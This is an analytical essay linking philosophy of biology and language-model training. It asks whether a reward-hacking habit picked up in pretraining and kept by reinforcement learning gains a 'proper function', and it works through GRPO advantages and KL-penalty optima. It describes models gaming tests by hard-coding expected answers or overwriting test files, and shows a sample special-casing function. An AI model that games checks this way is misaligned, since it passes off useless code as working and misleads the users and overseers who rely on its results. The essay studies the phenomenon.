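# Cheating dispositions learned in pretraining and maintained by reinforcement learning: do they acquire functions?

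## Two training stages, a coding example and the idea of a proper function

Large language models are programs that produce text, including computer code. Developers train them in stages, and in the later stages they often score a model's work automatically. A model can sometimes earn a high score without doing the intended task, for instance by tampering with the test that checks its work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Programmers have described many of these tricks for decades in forums, bug reports and textbooks, and models train on some of this text. So when a model cheats after scored training, it may have learned the trick in an earlier stage and been rewarded for it in a later one.

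Philosophers of biology have long argued about cases like this. Most people agree that hearts are for pumping blood, and on a popular view this is because natural selection favoured ancestors whose hearts pumped. That view is harder to apply to traits that arose for one reason, or for no reason, and that selection later kept for another. Whether a trained model's cheating has a function in the sense that a heart does depends largely on how we judge such traits.

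### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows more probable. *Controllable AI* (2026), a mathematical treatment of generative models, describes this as by far the largest stage and the one in which a model acquires its general capabilities. The result is a base model, which is fluent and knowledgeable but not yet fitted to any task. The procedure doesn't check whether code runs, and it trains the model to predict a post on how to fool a test in the same way as a post on how to write a good test.

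Supervised fine-tuning continues in the same way on a much smaller set of example inputs and outputs, which the model learns to imitate. If some examples contain cheating, the model learns to imitate that too.

Synthetic-document training is mostly a research tool. It is hard to find out which documents in a pretraining corpus taught a model a given trick, so researchers create documents that resemble pretraining text and train the model on those. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used them as a stand-in for facts about the testing environment that a model might have met earlier in its training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used them to implant the opinion that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The trained model expressed this opinion more often than the base model did, even under adversarial prompting and in debate, and it judged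 its own reward hacking more favourably. But the implanted opinion did not stop reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works on the model's own attempts. The model produces a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, a program or a person scores it, and an update rule makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. In symbols, training seeks weights $\theta$ that maximise

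$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)],$$

the average reward $R$ over outputs $x$ that the model itself generates. The subscript matters here. Pretraining and fine-tuning hold up a fixed text for the model to match, whereas RL can only reward what the model already happens to produce. For mathematics and code the reward usually comes from an automatic check, an arrangement that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

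### A model that special-cases

Suppose a coding model gets the task of writing a function that counts the prime numbers up to $n$. It sees three tests: the answer for 10 should be 4, for 20 it should be 8, and for 100 it should be 25. The model could write a real prime counter. It could also write this:

```python
def count_primes(n):
    if n == 10: return 4
    if n == 20: return 8
    if n == 100: return 25
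```

This is special-casing, which means writing code that returns the expected answers for the known tests instead of solving the problem. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of it. Before any RL, the model special-cases in 1% of its attempts. RL then gives a reward of 1 when all three tests pass and 0 otherwise. A correct prime counter and the program above both get 1. A genuine attempt that wrongly counts 1 as a prime gets 0, although it is far closer to what the user wanted than the special-casing program.

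Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, made the gap between the two kinds of success exact. They distinguish a proxy reward, which is 1 when the test program reports a pass, from a true reward, which is 1 when the answer really solves the problem, and they count an attempt as reward hacking when

$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{true}} = 0.$$

The experimenters use the true reward only for measurement and never give it to the model during training. In one evaluation, they showed models up to three tests per problem, hid the rest, and had a second model flag solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned constants that would not generalise.

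The 1% in the example is invented but plausible. To prepare fine-tuning data, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 worked attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct solution. They kept only the attempts that passed the tests, a common way of cleaning such data. The cheats also passed, and made up about 1.2% of the remaining attempts.

### Four things that "learned in pretraining" can mean

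The claim that this model learned to cheat in pretraining does not distinguish between knowledge of an exploit, the ability to carry it out, a disposition to use it, and a disposition that reward has since strengthened.

Knowledge is the weakest of these. A model knows about special-casing if it can explain, when asked, how a program could pass three tests without solving the problem. This knowledge need not come from training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* supplied it through synthetic documents in one set of runs and by describing the mechanisms in the model's standing instructions in another.

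For ability there are more careful definitions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance stays well above a baseline and survives small rewordings of the question and the prompt. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can draw it out, and absent if only further training would produce it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) works with the probability of success on a task, and sets one threshold near zero for practical impossibility and a higher one for reliable solving, so that lucky guesses do not count as skill. Someone might apply that second yardstick to the example and conclude that a model which special-cases 1% of the time can barely do it. This would be a mistake. The 1% says how often the model special-cases unasked. Asked outright for a program that hard-codes three answers, almost any current model would deliver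 one. (Other exploits, such as finding and overwriting the right test file, take real skill, and there the question of ability is less trivial.)

A disposition to cheat is a tendency to use an exploit under certain conditions, and the 1% measures this tendency. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested models on coding tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the task description. A model can pass such tests only by special-casing or some other hack, so the pass rate is a cheating rate. On another set of tasks in the same paper, the open model gpt-oss-20b already hacked often before the experimenters gave it any reward for hacking. Its disposition to hack therefore preceded their RL, but it may not have come from pretraining text, because OpenAI had post-trained the model before releasing it.

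If RL raises the rate in the example from 1% to 60%, "learned in pretraining" still fairly describes where the trick came from, but it poorly explains why the trick appears in most attempts. Only dispositions raise the question of function, because RL scores rollouts and cannot act on knowledge that never shows up in one.

### What a heart is for

A heart's function is to pump blood. It also makes a thumping sound, which is useful to doctors but isn't one of its functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists three things that philosophers commonly want from an account of this difference. Citing a function should help explain something. The account should also distinguish functions from accidental usefulness, such as the nose's ability to hold up glasses, and allow for malfunction.

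Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump; they are not there because they thump. The second half of the formula holds easily for special-casing, because passing tests is a consequence of it. The first half depends on what "there" means. If it asks how the model came to special-case at all, the answer is the text it trained on. If it asks why special-casing appears in sixty attempts out of a hundred and not in one, the answer has to mention that it passes tests. Wright himself did not usually take "is there" to mean "exists at all", which leaves the second reading open. (People may well have written about hard-coding because it passes tests, which muddies the first reading too. But nothing in pretraining scored the model for passing any.)

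Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, tied the "because" to natural selection. On her definition, an organism's trait has the proper function, or selected effect, of doing F if earlier traits of the same type did F, doing F contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their reproductive success, counting help to relatives), and this contribution caused natural selection to select the genotype that produces the trait. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, points out that the definition puts no limit on how long ago the selection took place. The definition is biological, and a model has no ancestors in the ordinary sense, so to apply it to the example we have to treat rollouts or versions of the model as organisms, and reward as fitness.

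Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected the idea that a part's function explains why the part is there. In his view, a function explains what a larger system can do. The heart's function is pumping because pumping explains how the body circulates blood. Freshwater protozoans have a contractile vacuole, a small organ that expels excess water. Marine protozoans have the same organ but no excess water to expel, and the explanation of its presence is almost certainly the same in both. Cummins argued that selection can weed out organisms with bad genetic plans but cannot change what a plan specifies. He also imagined a stone that fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic, where local people used it as a sundial for centuries. Telling the time may well be the stone's function, but it doesn't explain why the stone is there.

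Philosophers call functions of Cummins's kind causal-role functions, and special-casing qualifies for one very easily. It contributes to the model's capacity to pass tests, so it has a function relative to that capacity, and it already had one at 1%, before any reward. It has no function relative to the capacity to produce working software. Cummins's account is useful for describing how a system works, but a causal-role function does not depend on the behaviour's history, so the account cannot settle whether reward gave special-casing something it lacked before.

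The fallen stone is still a good model for a cheating disposition that is learned in pretraining and maintained by reinforcement learning. Suppose the villagers used the stone's shadow to tell the time, so they propped the stone up whenever it began to lean. The shadow's usefulness would then largely explain why the stone is still standing, though not how it got there.

### Malfunction and vestiges

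A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why doctors can call it damaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that an item can malfunction because it can have a function that it does not, or even cannot, perform. The norm is descriptive, so saying that an organ fails to do what selection favoured it for implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

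Causal-role accounts of function have trouble explaining malfunction. If a function is just a capacity to contribute, then a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood has lost the function and so cannot be failing at it. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, made this problem a main argument for historical definitions. Cummins's defenders usually reply that a part malfunctions when it cannot do what other parts of its type typically do. Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, answers with a case in which every heart seizes up at once. Pumping would then no longer be what hearts typically do, so none would be malfunctioning, unless "typical" includes what hearts did in the past. The objection has some force for language models, because one training run can shift nearly all of a model's attempts together. If special-casing reached 95% of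 attempts, a norm based on present frequency would classify a program that actually counts primes as abnormal. Some philosophers, including Paul Davies, doubt that biology needs a notion of malfunction at all.

A vestigial trait is one that has lost its function. Emus, for example, have small wings that are no longer used for flight, although selection favoured flight in their ancestors. A definition of function that counts selection from any time in the past seems to imply that the wings are still for flying. Several philosophers have therefore required that the selection be recent, while others emphasise a trait's origin and treat later uses as exaptations, or new uses of old traits.

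### The question

Pretraining gives a model a disposition to special-case tests, but not because special-casing made the model's own programs pass them. RL then rewards every attempt that passes, and the disposition spreads or at least persists. Does the disposition now have the proper function of making tests pass?

Training may not be the right kind of process to give dispositions functions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats it as a form of artificial selection and takes the function of a configuration of weights to be its role in reducing error during training. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is more cautious. It says it is widely accepted that models undergo something like learning, but less clear whether they undergo the relevant kind of selection.

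Even if they do, reward might have to do more than reinforce dispositions that already exist. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to adapt it for play, with colours and moulds. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but by their account its makers never reworked the basic product for that purpose, so it remains a water displacer that happens to lubricate. Grzankowski and colleagues liken language models to Play-Doh because fine-tuning and RL optimise them for new tasks. Their claim is about whole models, though, and a particular habit within a model could still be more like WD-40, with a new use it was never reworked for.

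If a cheating disposition learned in pretraining acquires a function when reinforcement learning maintains it, then "the model special-cases in order to pass the tests" gives part of the reason the behaviour is as common as it is. This would not mean that the model intends anything, just as a heart doesn't intend to pump. If the disposition acquires no function, the sentence describes only an effect and a use of the behaviour, and the model special-cases because of the text it learned from in pretraining.

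Whether special-casing has a proper function also affects what counts as a defect. Suppose the model special-cases but types 26 where the third test expects 25, and the test fails. If special-casing is for passing tests, this is a malfunction, and special-casing works properly when the program passes, even though that program is useless to the user. The coding system as a whole may still be defective, since its developers built it to write correct programs, just as a tumour's blood vessels can do their job in a sick animal. If special-casing has no proper function, neither program is a malfunction of the habit, and only the system that produced them can be called defective. If special-casing does have a proper function, and the developers later add hidden tests so that it stops earning reward but persists in a few attempts, it would be a vestige, somewhat like the emu's wing.

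## How reinforcement learning treats a behaviour the model already has

A cheating habit that is "merely maintained" by RL can survive in different ways. Sometimes RL leaves it alone. The habit can also survive because reward weeded out attempts that departed from it, or because it accompanied something else that earned reward. These histories have quite different implications for whether the habit has a function, and to tell them apart we have to look at what a single update does with a batch of attempts.

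### Sixteen attempts at one task

A popular update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. The model attempts the same task several times and each attempt gets a score. The rule turns each score into an advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

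$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. The update makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect is stronger the larger the advantage's magnitude. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 attempts per question. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained coding models with a default of 16.

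Suppose the model in the prime-counting task can't yet write a working prime counter, so only its special-casing programs pass. If one of the 16 rollouts special-cases, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The cheating rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about +3.87, and each failure gets about −0.26. The advantages for other mixtures are as follows.

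| Cheating rollouts out of 16 | Advantage of each cheat | Advantage of each failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | none present | 0 |

(When all rewards are equal the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations guard against this, and the advantages come out as zero.)

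With one cheat, most of the update goes into making that rollout more likely. With 15 cheats, most of it goes into making the one failure less likely. These look like different kinds of event, but Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved an identity that shows they are not. For pass-or-fail rewards with $k$ passes among $G$ rollouts, the update for one task is exactly

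$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average change in the weights that would make the passing rollouts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the corresponding average for the failing ones. The update always points from failing towards passing, which in this example means towards cheating. The multiplier $\sigma$ is the same for $k=1$ and $k=15$. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its multiplier is $\sigma^2$, which is also the same for both.

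The same reinforcement learning process that makes rare cheating common also keeps cheating common once it is established, by removing lapses. Biologists call the first case positive selection and the second purifying selection. The update rule is the same in both, so a philosopher who wants to treat reward's contribution differently in the two cases has to base the distinction on the behaviour's history.

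When a behaviour is universal, so that all 16 rollouts in a group cheat, their rewards do not differ and no update follows. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. If each rollout passes with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. When 1% of rollouts cheat, about 85% of groups of 16 are silent because they contain no cheat. At 50%, almost none are silent. At 99%, about 85% are silent again, because every rollout in them cheats. The formula is also accurate for real solve rates. For 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each, it predicts that 44% of groups of eight will be silent, and 43% of groups drawn from the recorded attempts were.

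Reward may therefore explain how a behaviour became universal even though reward no longer affects it. Reward would affect it again as soon as a group included an attempt without the behaviour. Until then, the only influence left in GRPO is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* adds this penalty to the training objective separately from the advantages, so it remains when they fall to zero. Bay and Yearick mention a method that does produce updates from groups whose attempts all receive the same reward, because it scores each attempt against a constant instead of the group mean. Their identity covers only the first step after sampling and leaves out the penalty.

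Rollouts can also earn the same reward while behaving differently. Suppose the model improves, and in one group ten rollouts count primes properly while six special-case the tests. All 16 pass, so every advantage is zero and the group's rewards neither reinforce nor discourage the cheating.

### Where a KL penalty would lead

A single update gives the direction of travel. To see where training would end up, it helps to look at the usual objective with its KL penalty, which charges the model for departing from its starting behaviour. For one task, training seeks the distribution $\pi$ over possible programs that maximises

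$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The reference $\pi_0$ is usually the model before RL. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the trained model's own outputs. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on outputs that the reference rarely produces. The coefficient $\beta$ determines how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

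This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Add a term $\lambda$ that forces the probabilities to sum to one, differentiate with respect to the probability of a single output $y$, and set the result to zero:

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

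$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The new probability is proportional to the starting probability times the exponential of reward over $\beta$. Physicists call this form the Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists knew it by the mid-2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

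With $\beta = 0.25$ and a reward of 1 for passing, the exponential is $e^4$, about 54.6, for any attempt that passes and 1 for any that fails. This example compares two models that both cheat in 1% of their attempts. The stronger coder solves the task honestly 10% of the time and the weaker one 0.1% of the time. For the stronger coder, the weights for honest solutions, cheats and failures are 10 × 54.6, 1 × 54.6 and 89. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the new shares.

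| | Honest success | Cheating | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger coder, before RL | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| Stronger coder, at the optimum | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| Weaker coder, before RL | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Weaker coder, at the optimum | 3% | 34% | 62% |

The same reward acting on the same initial rate of cheating leaves one model cheating in 8% of attempts and the other in 34%. Someone who saw only the weaker coder after training might conclude that RL had favoured cheating over honest work. It hadn't. The stronger coder has ten honest successes for each cheat before and after, and the weaker coder has ten cheats for each honest success before and after. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, prove the general result: with a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so their proportions among themselves stay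 as they were. (Wu and colleagues speak of correct outputs, but in the proof "correct" means only that the checker accepted them.)

Reward therefore explains why the trained model's programs pass so often, but not why they pass by cheating rather than by counting primes, because it doesn't change the ratio of cheating to honest passes that earlier training produced. The two rows of the table could also describe one model on an easy task and a hard one. Cheating would then spread mainly on tasks the model can't solve honestly.

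A penalty of 0.25 is heavy. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and Deng and colleagues used 0.001 by default, though these values aren't directly comparable with 0.25 because GRPO rescales the rewards first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, explains that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference supports. Failures would then almost disappear. The stronger coder would end at about 91% honest success and 9% cheating, and the weaker coder at about 9% honest success and 91% cheating.

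### How far real training departs from the formula

The calculation assumes that honest and cheating programs earn the same reward. If cheating programs earned 0.9 instead of 1, perhaps because a second check sometimes caught them, the ratio of cheating to honest success would fall by a third at $\beta = 0.25$. A weaker penalty makes the same difference in reward matter more, so at $\beta = 0.04$ the ratio would fall by more than nine-tenths.

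It also assumes that training reaches the optimum. In practice, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, nobody computes the best distribution by listing all possible responses. The model samples some, collects rewards and takes a step, and developers stop the run at some point. The path can matter, especially without a penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an idealised learner that has one adjustable number for each possible outcome and climbs smoothly towards higher average reward. The ratio between outcomes $i$ and $j$ then changes according to

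$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average reward. An honest success and a cheat have the same $a$, but each counts in proportion to how common it already is, so the commoner one pulls ahead. Applied to the stronger coder, the equation implies that honest solutions would outnumber cheats by about 250 to 1 by the time 99% of attempts pass. The KL formula keeps them at 10 to 1. For the weaker coder, the drift runs towards cheating.

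Sinha and colleagues call the collapse onto a single outcome inevitable. For equally rewarded outcomes, this is true only over a very long run, because the advantage of both shrinks as failures disappear and the drift becomes very slow. The drift can still make cheating displace honest success, or the reverse, even though both earn the same reward.

Real models follow neither idealisation closely. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on mixtures of mathematics datasets whose solutions had recognisable formats, then ran RL with a reward for correct answers. The models rapidly converged on the format of a single dataset. In one run, 62% of the model's solutions began in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. Within one pass through the questions, the TinyGSM format had taken over. Simple selection could explain this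 result, since TinyGSM-style solutions were more often right. In another run, with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting proportions were similar and TinyGSM-style solutions were again more accurate, but the model ended up writing almost exclusively in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and its accuracy dropped. Zhao and colleagues count this as a failure of RL. Across the two runs, neither a format's initial share nor its accuracy was enough to predict which format would take over.

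The result about ratios therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. If cheating and honest success earn equal reward, the reward gives no reason for the balance between them to shift. The balance may still shift in an actual run, but something other than a difference in reward must then explain it.

### What never turns up in a rollout

RL can reward only what the model already produces, because each update is an average over attempts the model made. An exploit that never appears in those attempts contributes nothing to the update, however much reward it would have earned.

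"Never" needs some care. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model gives every possible token some positive probability, and hence every finite program too. What matters is whether an exploit turns up within the number of attempts that a run makes. If its probability per attempt is $s$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-s)^n$. At 1% a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing it, and a run of any length will find it many times over. At one in a million, a run of 400 steps with 256 rollouts each has about a 10% chance of ever seeing it. (Deng and colleagues found that drawing more rollouts per task can bring hacking on sooner, as this would suggest.)

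The KL formula is badly misleading here. Suppose an exploit has a starting probability of one in a billion, nothing else earns reward, and $\beta$ is 0.04. The exponential is then about 72 billion, and by the formula, the optimal policy uses the exploit in nearly 99% of attempts. But a real run would need roughly a billion rollouts to sample it once.

Researchers face the same difficulty when they try to show that a model lacked a behaviour before RL. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a behaviour never occurs in 8,192 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as nearly 0.04%, at 95% confidence. Over a long run, that rate could produce dozens of rewarded rollouts.

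RL can still lead to new behaviours. All of a model's behaviours share the same weights, so reinforcing one can make a related one more likely until it starts to appear in rollouts. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after RL, with up to thousands of attempts per question. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its base model had never solved, but it no longer solved 175 that the base model could. Separately, they trained the same base model on the same dataset using either supervised fine-tuning or RL. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or widened the range of solvable questions on all six benchmarks, whereas RL narrowed it on four.

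A model may still be capable of behaviour that no longer appears in its rollouts. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tracked how RL changed the probability of valid solutions to arithmetic problems, token by token. The largest single drop was at the first number chosen, which determines what family of solution follows. RL had weakened the model's disposition to start alternative solutions without damaging its ability to continue them. Some families that appeared early in training were absent from 320 later samples. An exploit could disappear in the same way, and reward could not strengthen it again until something else, such as a change of prompt, brought it back into the rollouts.

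### Five routes of survival

A cheating disposition that came from earlier training can still be there after RL for at least five reasons.

It may have spread from rarity. Special-casing starts at 1%, a few groups contain it, those groups reward it, and its share climbs.

Removing lapses changes a model's visible behaviour much less. Suppose fine-tuning on contaminated examples has left a model that special-cases in 95% of its attempts and fails in the rest. RL might raise the rate to 99%, which would barely show in a before-and-after comparison. Yet at 95%, more than half of all groups of 16 attempts contain at least one failure, and every such group produces an update that makes failure less likely. A great deal of selection can therefore occur while the cheating rate looks flat.

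A behaviour can also persist through absence of variation. If every rollout earns the same reward, because they all cheat or because the ones that don't cheat also pass, the advantages are zero and the reward neither reinforces nor weakens the behaviour. A disposition can also persist because the RL tasks never elicit it. For example, a tendency to overwrite test files might never appear during a long run of RL on arithmetic.

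Carriage is the survival of a behaviour through updates that reward something else. GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so features that tend to accompany success become more common too. For example, programs might contain a correct prime counter and, above it, three unnecessary lines that return the expected answers for 10, 20 and 100. The programs would pass without those lines, but if such lines are more common in passing programs than in failing ones, the update makes them more common still. Zhao and colleagues observed a harmless candidate for carriage. One of their models began RL by mixing two styles of quotation mark around its docstrings and gradually settled on one. The choice doesn't affect what a Python program computes, and the reward depended only on the answer. Carriage would explain the change, though random drift might too.

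Finally, the KL penalty can retain a behaviour that earns no reward. In the formula, an unrewarded output keeps its starting weight while the weights of rewarded outputs grow, so its probability shrinks but does not reach zero. If the developers of the stronger coder had added hidden tests before RL, special-casing would have earned nothing from the start. At $\beta = 0.25$, the optimal policy would still special-case in about 0.16% of attempts. Like absence of variation and carriage, this retention is a form of what Schwartz calls non-selective maintenance.

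Experiments confirm that the penalty can preserve behaviour, but on some tasks a penalty strong enough to do this may also prevent much of the learning that RL is meant to produce. When Zhao and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, the model kept producing some solutions in a format that disappeared at the lower setting, and its accuracy on a single attempt was about the same. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports results for coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small model. On a task called PantryPlan, the highest setting kept solutions about as varied as they had been before RL, and the model still found a correct one within eight attempts 82.5% of the time. On a mathematical task, the same setting reduced success within eight attempts to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearsed solutions found during training.

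The behaviour the penalty preserves depends on the reference model, which can change during training. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that resets the reference to the current model at the start of each round. Suppose the weaker coder reaches its optimum, with 34% cheating, and the developers then reset the reference and add hidden tests that stop special-casing from earning any reward. With $\beta$ still at 0.25, the new optimum has about 66% honest success, 22% failure and 12% cheating. Without the reset, the same hidden tests would have brought cheating back down to about 1%. The penalty keeps cheating at 12% after the reset, but the level is that high only because special-casing was rewarded earlier.

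## The view that recent maintenance is enough

Many philosophers of biology think a trait's function depends on what selection has recently kept it for, however the trait first arose. Schwartz calls this the Modern History view. If this view is right, a model can learn to special-case from pretraining text and still special-case in order to pass tests, as long as recent reward is part of why the habit persists.

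### Why recent selection matters

Selection often first favoured a trait for something other than its present use. Feathers may have spread because they kept animals warm, and only later helped them fly. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate. Biologists know little about such early selection, and knowing more might only lead them to the wrong function, such as storing phosphate. Recent selection is easier to infer and more likely to have favoured the effects that biologists recognise as functions.

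This reason is even stronger for language models. Developers can rarely say which documents taught a model to special-case, but they can log every rollout in an RL run along with its score. The people who wrote about hard-coding may also have been joking, complaining or warning against it, so their purposes are a poor guide to what the habit does in a model.

Biologists also treat a trait's function and its evolutionary history as separate questions. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about an animal's behaviour: what mechanism causes it, what its current function is, how it evolved and how it develops. If selection from any period could give a trait its function, the question about function would overlap with the one about history. The Modern History view separates them by limiting functional explanation to recent selection. Schwartz doesn't find this distinction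 especially impressive, but he isn't sure that biology needs a sharper one.

Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, emphasises another reason, the need to deny functions to vestiges such as the emu's wing. Griffiths also allows a trait to be a vestige with respect to one function while it keeps another. Tooth-baring in some primates began as preparation for attack and later came to express anger, and in humans only the expressive function remains. Special-casing could likewise stop helping programs pass tests but survive because it keeps them short.

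Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, ask why the first of many selection pressures should have any special status. Feathers are common today partly because birds came to fly with them, so an explanation that mentions only their first use is incomplete. By the same reasoning, the text from which a model learned to special-case is only one cause of how often it does so now, and reward can be another even if it didn't create the habit.

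### Two definitions, clause by clause

Under Peter Godfrey-Smith's 1994 definition, which Schwartz quotes in full, an item has the function of doing F if and only if five conditions hold.

| Clause | Special-casing in a trained model |
|---|---|
| The item belongs to a family | The family is the special-casing of successive versions of the model |
| Members of the family are parts of biologically real systems of one type | False if taken literally, because a model isn't biological |
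| Copying passes on some property C | Each update starts from the previous weights, which carry the tendency to return known answers |
| Members exist now partly because earlier ones succeeded under recent selection, by adding to the fitness of their systems | True if cheating attempts recently outscored other attempts at the same tasks |
| Selection favoured members because they did F, through having C | True if the cheats earned reward by passing tests, and passed by returning the known answers |

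Godfrey-Smith counted a trait as having a function only if it helps the larger system containing it. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, explains this requirement with a fruit-fly gene that sabotages sperm carrying the rival copy. The gene ends up in 95–99% of the functional sperm of males with one copy, but males with two copies are sterile or die before they can breed. Selection favours the gene, yet biologists don't say that sabotage is its function. The requirement also matters outside biology. Special-casing meets it if a model's fitness is the reward it earns, but would resemble the fruit-fly gene if fitness meant producing working software.

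Griffiths would say that even such a gene has a function, though relative to the gene itself rather than to the fly. Similarly, the galls on an oak have a function for the wasp whose genes produce them, but not for the tree. On this approach, special-casing could have a function relative to reward while doing nothing for the user.

On his own definition, a trait has the proper function F if and only if a proximal selective explanation of why some systems currently have it must cite F as part of the fitness the trait confers. The words "must cite" exclude side effects. If special-casing earned reward only by passing tests, an explanation of its success has to mention passing tests but not how the code looks.

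A trait can acquire a function while it becomes rarer. Griffiths criticises a version of Neander's definition that required the trait to have become more common, and asks only why the proportion of systems with the trait is not zero. Suppose some animals that fight enter a population that settles every dispute by posturing. The share of posturers falls, but those that remain are there because posturing spares them injury. Garson adds the example of the ruff, a bird in which about 1% of males mimic females. Selection keeps this form rare, but its unusual features still have functions. Similarly, suppose developers add hidden tests to most tasks and special-casing falls from 40% of attempts to 15%. If the remaining 15% is there because special-casing still passes the tests on the other tasks, it can have the function of passing them.

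"Proximal" limits the explanation to what Griffiths calls the last evolutionarily significant period. For a given trait, this is a period long enough that, at the expected mutation rate and population size, enough variants would have arisen for the trait to regress significantly if it contributed nothing to fitness. The classic example is the loss of eyes in cave animals.

For special-casing, the closest equivalent is the number of updates the habit would take to fade if it stopped earning reward. Suppose 99% of attempts special-case and 1% solve the task honestly. Once special-casing stopped earning reward, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts would contain an honest success, and the update from each such group would make special-casing less likely. With 16 groups per step, there would be two or three such groups per step on average, so the period would be short. If only one attempt in 10,000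 were an honest success, such a group would appear about once in 39 steps. If the model could never solve the task honestly, every attempt would fail and no group would produce an update from reward. Without a KL penalty, the habit might then never fade.

Under both definitions, with the biological clause relaxed, special-casing gets the function of passing tests if it has recently spread after being rare, or if reward has recently removed lapses in which the model didn't special-case. This holds even though the model first learned to special-case from text.

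### Useful traits that selection is not maintaining

Schwartz objects that many traits with obvious functions may fail this test. Selection requires heritable variation that affects fitness. A trait can be vital to every member of a species and still undergo no recent selection, because no member has lacked it. Selection can itself help reduce variation in an important trait by favouring genetic arrangements that protect it from disruption. Schwartz cites an experiment in which Stearns and Kawecki inserted pieces of DNA into fruit flies to cause random genetic changes, and the traits that mattered more to fitness varied less.

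Variation may also disappear for a reason unrelated to the function in question. Schwartz imagines birds born with feathers that are worse for flying and also worse at keeping out the cold. If these birds die of cold before they fly, the better feathers prevail because they are warmer, not because they are better for flight. A real example is the gene Syk in mice. Researchers bred mice without it to study its apparently crucial role in the development of immune cells called B cells. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because Syk is also needed for developing blood vessels. Selection may therefore maintain the gene because of its role in the embryo, regardless of its role in immunity.

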